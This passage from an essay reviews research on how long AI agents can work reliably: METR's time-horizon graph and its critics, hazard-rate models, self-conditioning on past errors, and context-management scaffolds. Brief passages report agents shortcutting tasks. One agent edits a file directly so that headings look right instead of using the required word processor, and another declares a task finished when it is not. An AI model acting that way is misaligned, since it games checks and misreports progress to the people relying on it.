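Other critics object to the benchmark itself, and METR accepts much of their criticism. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the graph tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Some of the best evidence for this comes from METR's own 2025 paper, which scored tasks longer than a minute on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a penalty for a single mistake or an environment that changes during the task. Both are common in real work. On the messier half of the tasks, no model succeeded more than 30 percent of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

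METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones. It keeps the tasks self-contained so they are fair to both people and agents. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of a professional's usual work. The 30 percent figure is for models released up to early 2025, so it is too old to show how current agents do on messy tasks. The internal data from OpenAI are better evidence for Witkin's point.

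Witkin also worries that models have seen the answers. Of the 35 task families that Witkin could trace in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks without solutions. METR later tested Claude Opus 4.6 without the public tasks, and its result dropped. A few RE-Bench problems accounted for nearly all of the drop, which suggests that this exposure matters less than one might fear.

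The objection to the human sample is harder to answer. METR found its participants mainly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin calculates that each task's human time is based on about three successful attempts. METR describes the participants as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they are not typical engineers. If they are faster than average, the times are too short for an ordinary engineer, but their unfamiliarity with the projects makes the times longer. Like other errors in the human times, both affect the horizon's length more than its growth.

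Participants were also paid $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so they earned more by working slowly. Witkin considers this bizarre in a study of how long tasks take. But the bonuses partly offset the incentive, because the fastest person to succeed at a task received the full hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on it. If the average was four hours, the bonus was four hours' pay, so an extra hour of work paid off only if it reduced the chance of finishing first by less than 25 percentage points. The bonus gave people a good reason to hurry only while they thought they could still win it.

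In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argue that human time is the wrong measure altogether. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage, for example, depends on its length and on whether the person knows the script. They say one could assemble a set of such tasks that takes people 30 seconds on average and another that takes 20 minutes, with GPT-4 succeeding half the time on each. METR's published horizon for GPT-4 was 4 minutes.

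METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, which is a strong argument against talking about *the* time horizon of a model. Within one kind of work, though, the time a task takes people can still be a useful guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's mostly software tasks, longer tasks are harder for AI on average over most of the range of task lengths.

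Marcus and Davis also point out that METR had tested only software tasks, and that its social media posts left out the paper's careful qualifications. A few months later, METR looked at other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from different levels. They were about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision, partly because the models were bad at reading the screen. The trend therefore seems to extend beyond software, but the length of the horizon in one field can't be applied to another.

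A year later, Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complained that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could ruin the result. On GPT-5's fitted curve, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute, compared with 137 minutes for the 50% horizon. If one task in a hundred were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length.

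METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. That is reasonable for clean tasks, but OpenAI's figures suggest it may not be true of real work, where the implied 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% one. Marcus seems to be right that the missing data matter, especially for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

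### Code that passes its tests but fails review

Automatic tests check whether code works, but the people who maintain a program also care whether the code is readable, is documented and includes its own tests. METR has run two studies of how often agents' code meets both standards.

METR published *Research Update* in August 2025, and its results are now out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average. METR scored the agent's code with the developers' tests, which the agent could not see. The code passed 38 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

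METR's researchers then read 15 of the solutions and judged that the projects could not have accepted any of them as they were. Only four had passed the tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar checks. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original work took.

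A sample of four is tiny, and both projects have unusually high standards. The reviewers were also METR's own staff, who knew that an AI had written the code.

The second study, which METR published in March 2026, fixed several of these flaws. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects, each with tests that check the solution. Four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 solutions that five AI models wrote for 95 of the problems. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written the code. They either accepted each solution or asked for changes and gave a reason.

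The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68 percent, so even good code has a fair chance of failing this kind of review. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68 percent. A model with a 34 percent approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

After the adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed. Many of the rejections were for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, but some solutions that passed the tests broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

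Newer models made different mistakes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many solutions went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved. METR also found weak evidence that scores under review were rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR counted only the models that had been the best at their release. The newest model in the study is from September 2025, so maintainers might no longer reject half of what agents write.

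The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study. A larger change gives an agent more chances to break a convention or disturb other code, so the problem may be worse on long tasks. Comparing the two studies can't confirm this, because they used different models and projects.

Even a loss that didn't grow with task length would greatly shorten a horizon. If reviewers rejected half of all passing solutions at every task length, an agent could never succeed more than 50% of the time, so it would have no 80% horizon. Naam's figures of 9 and 16 minutes may be so low partly because people at work apply similar standards, although OpenAI's classifier may be more lenient than a maintainer.

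The agents in both studies had only one try, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the code. METR therefore doesn't treat the rejections as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and it thinks better instructions would prevent many of them. A round of comments would probably get many more submissions accepted. But maintainers need time to read the code and write those comments, and a larger token budget for the agent doesn't provide it.

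## How errors accumulate over many steps

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, both on METR's benchmark and inside OpenAI. The simplest explanation is that longer tasks have more steps, any step can go wrong, and a single mistake ruins the result. This model has one parameter, the step accuracy p, which is the probability that an agent carries out one step correctly.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, spell out its two assumptions. Step accuracy stays the same throughout the task, whatever has happened so far, and the agent never corrects a mistake. The chance of getting through t steps is then p^t. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon in steps:

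H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, it can take 69 steps with a 50 percent chance of making no errors. With p = 0.999, it can take 693. Requiring a higher overall success rate shortens this horizon quickly. With p = 0.99, the agent can take 22 steps at an 80 percent success rate, but only one at 99 percent.

When step accuracy p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the horizon ten times longer but barely changes the score on a test of single steps. If a developer starts at 99 percent and halves the error rate every year, step accuracy rises by half a point in the first year, a quarter of a point in the second and an eighth in the third, while the horizon doubles every year. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can therefore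 give the illusion that progress is slowing.

The two assumptions are for illustration, and neither is quite true. Step accuracy can fall during a run, which the next section covers, and agents fix some of their mistakes.

The model also doesn't specify what causes a 2 percent error rate. *A slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing …*, a LessWrong post about METR's chart, treats the rate as the share of subtasks that the agent doesn't yet know how to do. Such an agent fails the same subtasks however often it tries. Another agent might be able to do every subtask but fail at random 2 percent of the time, in which case retrying or voting among several attempts would usually help. Both agents have a 50% horizon of about 34 subtasks.

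### A half-life for agents

The number of steps in a task depends on the agent and its scaffold, so Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, measured tasks by the time a person would need, as METR does. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent that has not yet failed has about the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. This chance is the hazard rate. If it is constant, each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. The half-life is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which is METR's 50% horizon.

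If an agent is equally likely to fail at every point in a task, doubling the task's length squares its chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so an agent with a one-day horizon can't be counted on to produce two days of work just by running longer.

Ord's curve fitted the results of six agents in METR's 2025 paper about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 32 percent as long as the 50% horizon. METR measured 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the difference is within the margin of error. The predicted 99% horizon is a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length about six doublings later, or about 22 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

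Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. METR's participants succeeded on about half of the 90-minute tasks. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20 percent.

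Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), a fuller version of the essay, adds that, whatever the shape of the curve, all of an agent's horizons grow by the same factor only if its hazard rate falls by that factor throughout the task. METR's 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same rate, which fits a uniform reduction. But in OpenAI's internal figures, the implied 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% one, so the reduction wasn't uniform and the improvement was mostly on longer tasks.

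### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's retraction

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines and patients fail. It has a second number, k, that lets the hazard rate change during the task. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's half-life model. The hazard rate rises over time if k is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. With k = 0.6, for example, it drops by about 24 percent each time the elapsed human time doubles.

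Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but k did not change systematically with size. Hamilton concluded that agents don't accumulate errors, and that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later.

The analysis changed Ord's mind. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate and put k at about 0.6 for most agents. The difference is easiest to see for an agent (or a person) with a 50% horizon of ten hours:

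| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

A lower k helps on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and hurts on shorter ones. The bottom right entry of 0.4 seconds is absurd, since hardly any work task is that short, and it shows that the formula is unreliable this far from the data.

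### Nobody knows the 99% horizon

METR's log-logistic curve fits the data as well as the Weibull curve, or slightly better. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve fit better for seven models, and the log-logistic curve fit slightly better when all the models were analyzed together. METR (2026) tested how well both curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and they did about equally well.

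The log-logistic and Weibull curves give almost the same success rates near the 50% horizon but very different ones at high reliability. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is 20 times longer on the log-logistic curve than on the Weibull. In the ten-hour example, it would be about 10 minutes on the log-logistic curve, compared with 31 seconds on the Weibull. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, but considers the 99% horizon very uncertain.

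Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the two curves apart where failures are as rare as one in 10,000, and METR's suite has 228. Both curves might also be wrong about easy tasks. To allow for careless failures, METR tried a version of its curve in which success never exceeds 99.5%, which means there is no 99.9% horizon. That version predicted the left-out tasks about as well as the other curves did.

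A company that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred can't use a 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, to decide how long a task to delegate. To find out, it would have to run the agent hundreds of times on short tasks of the kind it cares about.

### A falling average hazard rate can mislead

Hamilton's reading assumes that the hazard rate within a task has the same shape as the average over many tasks. But a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling average even if the hazard rate is constant within each task.

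Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. On three-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 12.5 percent of the hard ones and 88 percent of the easy ones, or 50 percent overall. On six-hour tasks, it succeeds at 2 percent and 77 percent, or 39 percent overall. If all tasks had the same constant hazard rate, 50 percent success at three hours would imply 25 percent at six. A Weibull curve fitted to the two averages has k = 0.44, which suggests that the hazard rate falls as the agent works, even though it is constant on each task. The average declines more slowly because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at three hours, so making the tasks longer eliminates few further successes.

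Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. He also raised a similar one for people, because the human curve combines participants of different ability. METR's tasks do seem to vary in this way, since Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same task usually had the same result.

Researchers dispute how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than a minute for tasks picked at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that some of this variation probably comes from errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The statistician had used a similar method and obtained 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

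A fixed risk at the start of each task could also make the average hazard rate fall. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that this risk could come from the difficulty of understanding the specification, which might be about the same for short and long tasks. The hazard rate would then really fall during the task, but only because the agent had finished interpreting the instructions.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Of the 20 models Zhao fitted on METR's January 2026 suite, 19 met this condition. The curve could even come from tasks with rising hazard rates, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

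Repeated runs can distinguish these cases. If the hazard rate is constant within a task, two runs are exactly as likely to both succeed as one run of a task of the same kind that is twice as long. In the example above, the average chance that two runs of a three-hour task both succeed is 39 percent, the same as for one run of a six-hour task. If the hazard rate falls within tasks, the task with the same chance of success in a single run is more than twice as long, and if the rate rises, it is less than twice as long.

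In METR's data, the median ratio was about 1.6, which suggests a rising hazard rate. No model's 95% interval clearly indicated a falling rate. On METR's older suite, the intervals for the five strongest models all indicated a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. On the newer suite, the intervals for nine of the ten strongest models indicated a rising rate across all tasks, but none did across only the tasks that people had actually timed.

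The evidence for a rising hazard rate is therefore weak. Zhao's test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A ratio below two might only mean that longer tasks are harder per minute of human time, not that the hazard rate rises during a run. Settling the question would require running agents on the same task at several lengths.

Hamilton's k is still useful for predicting how often an agent will succeed at a random task of a given length, but it doesn't show that agents get more reliable as they go. Hamilton suggests training models to lower their hazard rate over the course of a task, as people seem to. If the average hazard rate falls because the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones, it would make more sense to find out what the hard tasks have in common and train on that.

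### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In the p^t model, recovering from errors lengthens the horizon more than a modest improvement in step accuracy does. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them. Only one step in a thousand then does lasting damage, the same as if the agent made 90 percent fewer mistakes and repaired none, so the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693.

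Recovery could also make horizons grow faster than exponentially. If the share of mistakes that the agent repairs rises steadily from 50 to 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, the horizon grows by 25 percent, then 33, 50 and 100 percent. With exponential growth, the percentage would be the same each time. In this model, an agent that repaired every mistake could finish a task of any length if it had enough time.

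Repairs take steps too, and those steps can also go wrong. If 1 percent of steps go wrong, a five-step repair causes an average of 0.05 new mistakes, and the whole job takes about 5 percent longer than it would without errors. A 50-step repair causes an average of half a new mistake, and the job takes twice as long. If repairs average more than 100 steps, each one causes more than one new mistake on average, so mistakes accumulate faster than the agent can fix them. A slightly better model might need only 80 steps per repair, and could then finish a project that its predecessor never would, though it would take five times as many steps as it would without errors.

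How quickly an agent notices a mistake therefore matters, because later work builds on the mistake and makes it take longer to fix. This happened with the first month of code from Heumann's agents. A bigger token budget lets an agent fix the mistakes it has noticed, but the ones it never notices still limit how far it can get.

There is little direct evidence on how well AI systems recover from errors. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons partly to greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that agents rarely recovered after a first error, but most of the nine models in the study were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

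In one of Mittal's tasks, the agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time, so the chain can be made longer without changing the work at each step. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87 percent of the time with eight links. If its accuracy per step had stayed constant, it would have succeeded 76 percent of the time with sixteen links, but it managed only 13 percent. Other models' results were less regular, and the number of runs seems to have been small. Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks are unreliable, because they give 42 percent success on eight-step tasks from an average step accuracy of 0.61, when 0.61^8 is about 2 percent.

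METR's horizons also don't yet show whether growth is faster than exponential. Moss fitted several growth curves to the data available in February 2026 and found that exponential and faster-than-exponential curves fit equally well. The average forecast for reaching a one-month horizon was September 2028 on the exponential curve and November 2027 on an accelerating one. If recovery were already speeding up growth, the doubling time should keep shrinking, but it has changed little for models released since 2024.

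### Different breaking points in different kinds of work

If an agent were equally accurate at every step, its success rate would fall smoothly as tasks got longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) introduced *HORIZON*, a benchmark that tests how agents fail as simple tasks are made longer. It covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. The paper defines a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight actions, even if an agent repeats a failed click fifty times.

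They started with tasks that agents could already do. For websites and operating systems, they picked ones that GPT-5-mini had completed without a failure. They then lengthened the tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks, or by joining separate tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted more than 700 tasks, with three runs at each setting, for a total of over 3,100 runs.

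In all four areas, success dropped sharply beyond a certain point instead of falling in proportion to length. Website tasks collapsed after very little lengthening, whereas operating system and database tasks held up for longer. The robot tasks fell steeply from the start:

| Length of robot task | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | 96% |
| Second | 41% | 26% |
| Third | 26% | 11% |
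| Longest | 7% | 4% |

The middle rows are imprecise, with standard deviations of up to 23 percentage points, but the drop is much larger than the p^t model predicts. If the second level were twice as long as the first, constant accuracy would give 86 percent for GPT-5-mini and 93 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. A possible reason appears in one failed run, in which the right arm picked up a cube and then reached for a second one while still holding the first. Picking up either cube is easy, but the combined task also requires putting the first cube down, which neither task requires on its own.

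The robot agents also could not recover from mistakes, because they had to write the whole plan before the simulator carried it out. An agent that could look at the table after each movement might notice that its gripper was full and put the cube down, so these figures probably overstate how quickly robot tasks become impossible.

The comparison between areas is also flawed, because Wang and colleagues mainly joined separate tasks together for websites and robots but inserted extra steps for operating systems and databases. Joining adds a whole task at each level, while an inserted step may add only one or two permission checks. The areas where performance broke down early were therefore also those where each level probably added the most work. Choosing tasks that GPT-5-mini had just completed may also have exaggerated the first drop on websites, since some of those successes were probably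 lucky.

Even so, the number of steps at which agents break down probably differs a lot between kinds of work, as METR's much shorter time horizons for visual computer use also suggest. The models tested in HORIZON date from 2025, so current agents should break down later in all four areas. But step accuracy measured on database queries would still be a poor guide to how many steps an agent can manage on a website.

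## What is lost as the record of a task grows

An agent can also get worse at the same kind of step as a run goes on. By the thousandth step of a rebuilding job, its context window holds a long record of commands, error messages, wrong guesses and abandoned fixes, and the model takes in all of it before choosing the next action. The model may overlook a fact among a hundred thousand other tokens, or copy its own earlier mistakes. When the scaffold cuts or summarizes the record to make room, it may remove something that a later step needs.

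Shortening the record should reduce distraction and hide old mistakes from the model, but it also loses information. Whoever builds the scaffold therefore needs to know which of these problems does the most damage.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues, whose formula for the horizon assumes constant accuracy, also ran the founding experiment on why accuracy isn't constant. They chose a very simple task so that little else could go wrong. The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives one word, looks up its number, adds that to a running total and reports the new total. The model gets all the knowledge it needs from the dictionary and the plan from the words, so it only has to carry out the plan. In the main test it had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

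Five of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first turn right almost every time. But the chance of having made no mistakes fell quickly with each turn, and for the best model, Qwen3-32B, it was below 50 percent within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns to fall that far. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, but they had trouble when they had to do both and keep a running total.

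Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake couldn't by itself lower later scores. Mittal found that accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third, but if one wrong balance makes every later balance wrong, accuracy would fall like that even if no step got harder.

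To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the model does worse than at turn 1 even when all the earlier answers are right, the length of the record must be the cause. Any further drop in accuracy as the share of wrong answers rises comes from the mistakes, because the length hasn't changed.

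Both effects appeared, but length mattered less for larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. But even these did worse the more errors their history contained, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to continue text in the most likely way, since a long list of wrong sums is likely to be followed by another wrong sum.

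Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards right answers over likely continuations, or because the reasoning from earlier turns drops out of the record, which leaves less to mislead the model. Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps did not prevent the effect.

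Reasoning consists of extra tokens, so run-time compute does fix this part of the problem, at least in the running sum. Reasoning also lets a model do more within one turn. Even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once without it, but with it GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 with at least 80 percent accuracy. How a model spends the tokens matters, though. A majority vote among many direct answers from a Gemma3 model used about as many tokens as reasoning and helped very little. When models were told to recheck the total at every turn, Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

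Keeping a running sum is very different from real agent work, so Sinha and colleagues went through other researchers' notes on failed runs. They estimated that self-conditioning, or something like it, caused 20 percent of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household chores described in text). These estimates are weak evidence because they are based on agents repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent may repeat a failed search simply because it has found no better option.

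### Wrong drafts still mislead reasoning models

Later experiments suggest that reasoning reduces the influence of old mistakes without removing it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a wrong draft solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. One wrong draft lowered the score of OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B by an average of 33 percentage points across four sets of competition mathematics problems. It lowered GPT-5's score by only about 3 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by about 2. The four sets contained just 60 problems in all, and on one set GPT-5 did slightly better with the wrong draft than without it. The drafts also came from weaker open models, and GPT-5's own mistakes are probably more convincing and might mislead it more.

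Even the Qwen3 family was vulnerable here, with Qwen3-32B falling from 65 to 41 percent on one set. The result may differ from the running sum because a failed solution gives the model more to copy. An old total is just a number that the model can ignore, whereas a failed solution contains a line of reasoning about the problem. An agent's record of three failed attempts to fix a bug is more like a failed solution than an old total.

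Wrong drafts influenced models' new attempts even when the prompt labeled them as wrong. Cheng and colleagues showed this with the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. A program can compare the structure of solutions, and the models' new attempts were closer to the wrong draft than attempts made from scratch were. Extra compute steadily improved GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy when it was used for a majority vote among separate attempts, but accuracy fell from round to round when the model kept revising its own answers.

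*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when seven open models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing mistakes, more than 75 percent of their wrong answers repeated one of those mistakes. Some of this repetition would be expected by chance. With four options per question, a model that had seen one wrong option and chose among the wrong options at random would repeat it a third of the time, and a model that had seen two would repeat one of them two-thirds of the time.

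### Long records in agent work

The largest reported drop in agents' performance comes from *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers split each of 56 web tasks that agents had already completed into two parts, so that the second made sense only if the agent remembered the first. An agent might look up hotels near an airport and later be asked for restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history reached a chosen length, up to 150,000 tokens.

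Without the unrelated tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 44 percent of the time and o4-mini, a reasoning model, 46 percent. At 150,000 tokens, those rates fell to 3 percent and 21 percent. Both agents often got stuck repeating an action that didn't work, and telling them to watch for such loops rarely helped. Some agents carried on with the latest unrelated task, such as looking for restaurants on Yelp when they should have been looking for a theme park map. Another went back to the right cruise company but forgot the route, ran a general search and declared the task finished.

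Length probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Adding the unrelated tasks also moved the agent to an unrelated website, and it had to work out from the record where to return. Across all the lengths tested, GPT-4.1 failed to get back to the right site in 72 percent of its runs. Most of the drop may therefore come from having to find one old fact in the record, however long the record is. Success did fall sharply as soon as any unrelated tasks were added.

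Other benchmarks suggest that a record's contents matter as well as its size. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that at the same total length, models did worse when the answer was buried in dense tool output. Models also struggled to keep track of things that changed over many steps. On *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), most models succeeded less often in runs where a tool had returned an overlong result, though tasks that produce such results may be harder. Using the record poorly can also make it longer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a study in which coding agents in long conversations increasingly reread files, repeated failed commands and wrote redundant summaries.

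All of these tests used models from 2025 or early 2026. For the newest models, the better evidence is about the effects of shortening the record.

### Cutting and summarizing

The crudest remedy is to delete everything except the last few turns. This worked very well in the running sum, where the model stayed accurate for longer the fewer turns Sinha and colleagues kept. The model needs only the latest total from the record to continue, so deleting older turns removes past mistakes without removing useful information.

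Mittal got the opposite result on tasks such as tracking several account balances. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 when the model had the full history, and by about 0.50 when it had a shortened history with the current state carried forward. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the text. But shortening the history also removes information. The result shows that losing this information hurt these mostly small or old models more than the shorter text helped them, so long text could still be harmful.

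Summarizing keeps more than cutting does, but the losses can add up because each summary replaces the one before it. If each summary had a 95 percent chance of keeping a detail from the first day, that detail would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten summaries. Later losses should be rarer, though, because a detail that has survived several summaries is probably one the model tends to keep. The reasons behind a decision seem especially easy to lose. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complained that after a summary, Claude Code would often undo an optimization they had worked hard on together, because the explanation for it was gone.

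In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA researchers tested four models from late 2026 on 90 questions about US federal finances, which the agents had to answer by searching a large collection of documents. In the standard set-up, the scaffold had the history summarized whenever the context window was 80 percent full and kept only the instructions and the ten latest events word for word. In the alternative, the model decided which part of the history to summarize and when, and it could reopen the originals from an archive.

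With a window of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 21 percent of the questions correctly in the standard set-up and 56 percent when it managed its own record. The model and window size were the same, so the difference came from the scaffold. One reason may be that ten recent events can include several long documents, which leave little room for anything else in a small window. The advantage shrank as the window grew and was much smaller on a set of 22 machine learning competitions.

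GPT-6.1 Sol reopened archived material after at least 19 percent of its summaries. Kimi K3 did so after 7 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro after 3 percent, but they also compressed much less. In a scaffold that deletes the originals, a model would have to do without that material or find it again.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, summarized its record in only 4 percent of tasks, and it usually gave an answer and stopped when the scaffold warned that the context window was nearly full. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved similarly a year earlier, so a problem that seemed to disappear with Opus 4.5 can return under other conditions.

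In the experiment, losing information seems to have lowered the scores of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro more than reading a longer record would have. The standard set-up told models to wait until the window was 85 percent full before summarizing. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 first summarized when a 128,000-token window was 29 percent full. In windows of that size or larger, both models scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with it. With 90 questions, some of that difference could be chance, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable change. Devoto and colleagues also imitated long tasks by shrinking the window rather than running an agent for a week.

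### Notes and retrieval

An agent can also write notes to a file and read them again after the scaffold clears its window. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has an experimental mode that combines notes with a command for starting a fresh window. A note survives word for word, however many times the window fills up, but the agent loses anything it did not think worth writing down. Notes can also preserve mistakes. If an agent writes that the parser is finished when it isn't, every later window starts with that error, and the evidence against it may no longer be in the window.

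With retrieval, the scaffold stores the whole record outside the window and the agent searches it when needed. Nothing is deleted, but the agent has to realize there is something to look for. Search is also better at finding a fact than at working out the current state of the task. If an agent has changed a setting twelve times, a search for the setting's name returns twelve passages that look equally relevant, and only the most recent is still true. This may be why *AgentLongBench* found that neither retrieval nor other memory add-ons reliably helped agents keep track of a changing situation.

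Chung and colleagues added a step in which the model first summarized the parts of its history relevant to the current request. The full history stayed in the context window, so no information was lost. The step modestly improved results for three models at 150,000 tokens, but it required an extra model call for every action.

### A separate record of the task

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a scaffold from Alibaba, takes the record of progress away from the agent that does the work. It divides a long task into as many as 25 rounds, each with three roles:

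- A manager keeps a list of requirements, files and facts, and marks each as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It can't see or touch the computer. It chooses one subtask and writes down what would count as finishing it.
- An executor starts with an empty window, receives the list and the subtask, and works for up to 30 minutes. The scaffold then deletes the record of its work, apart from a short report.
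- An auditor, also with an empty window, inspects the files and screens without changing anything. The manager marks an item as completed only if the auditor found evidence for it.

In one test, an agent without this scaffold had to examine network traffic. It noticed that a dialog box had stopped responding but kept going back to it for more than 400 steps. With the new scaffold, the failure was added to the list, later executors collected the missing evidence elsewhere, and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.92. In another test, the agent without the scaffold scored zero because it made a document's headings look right by editing the file directly, although the task required it to use the word processor. With the new scaffold, it used the word processor, the auditor confirmed all 15 headings, and the score was 0.89.

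The results were better on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | Success before | Success with LongHorizon-Harness | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
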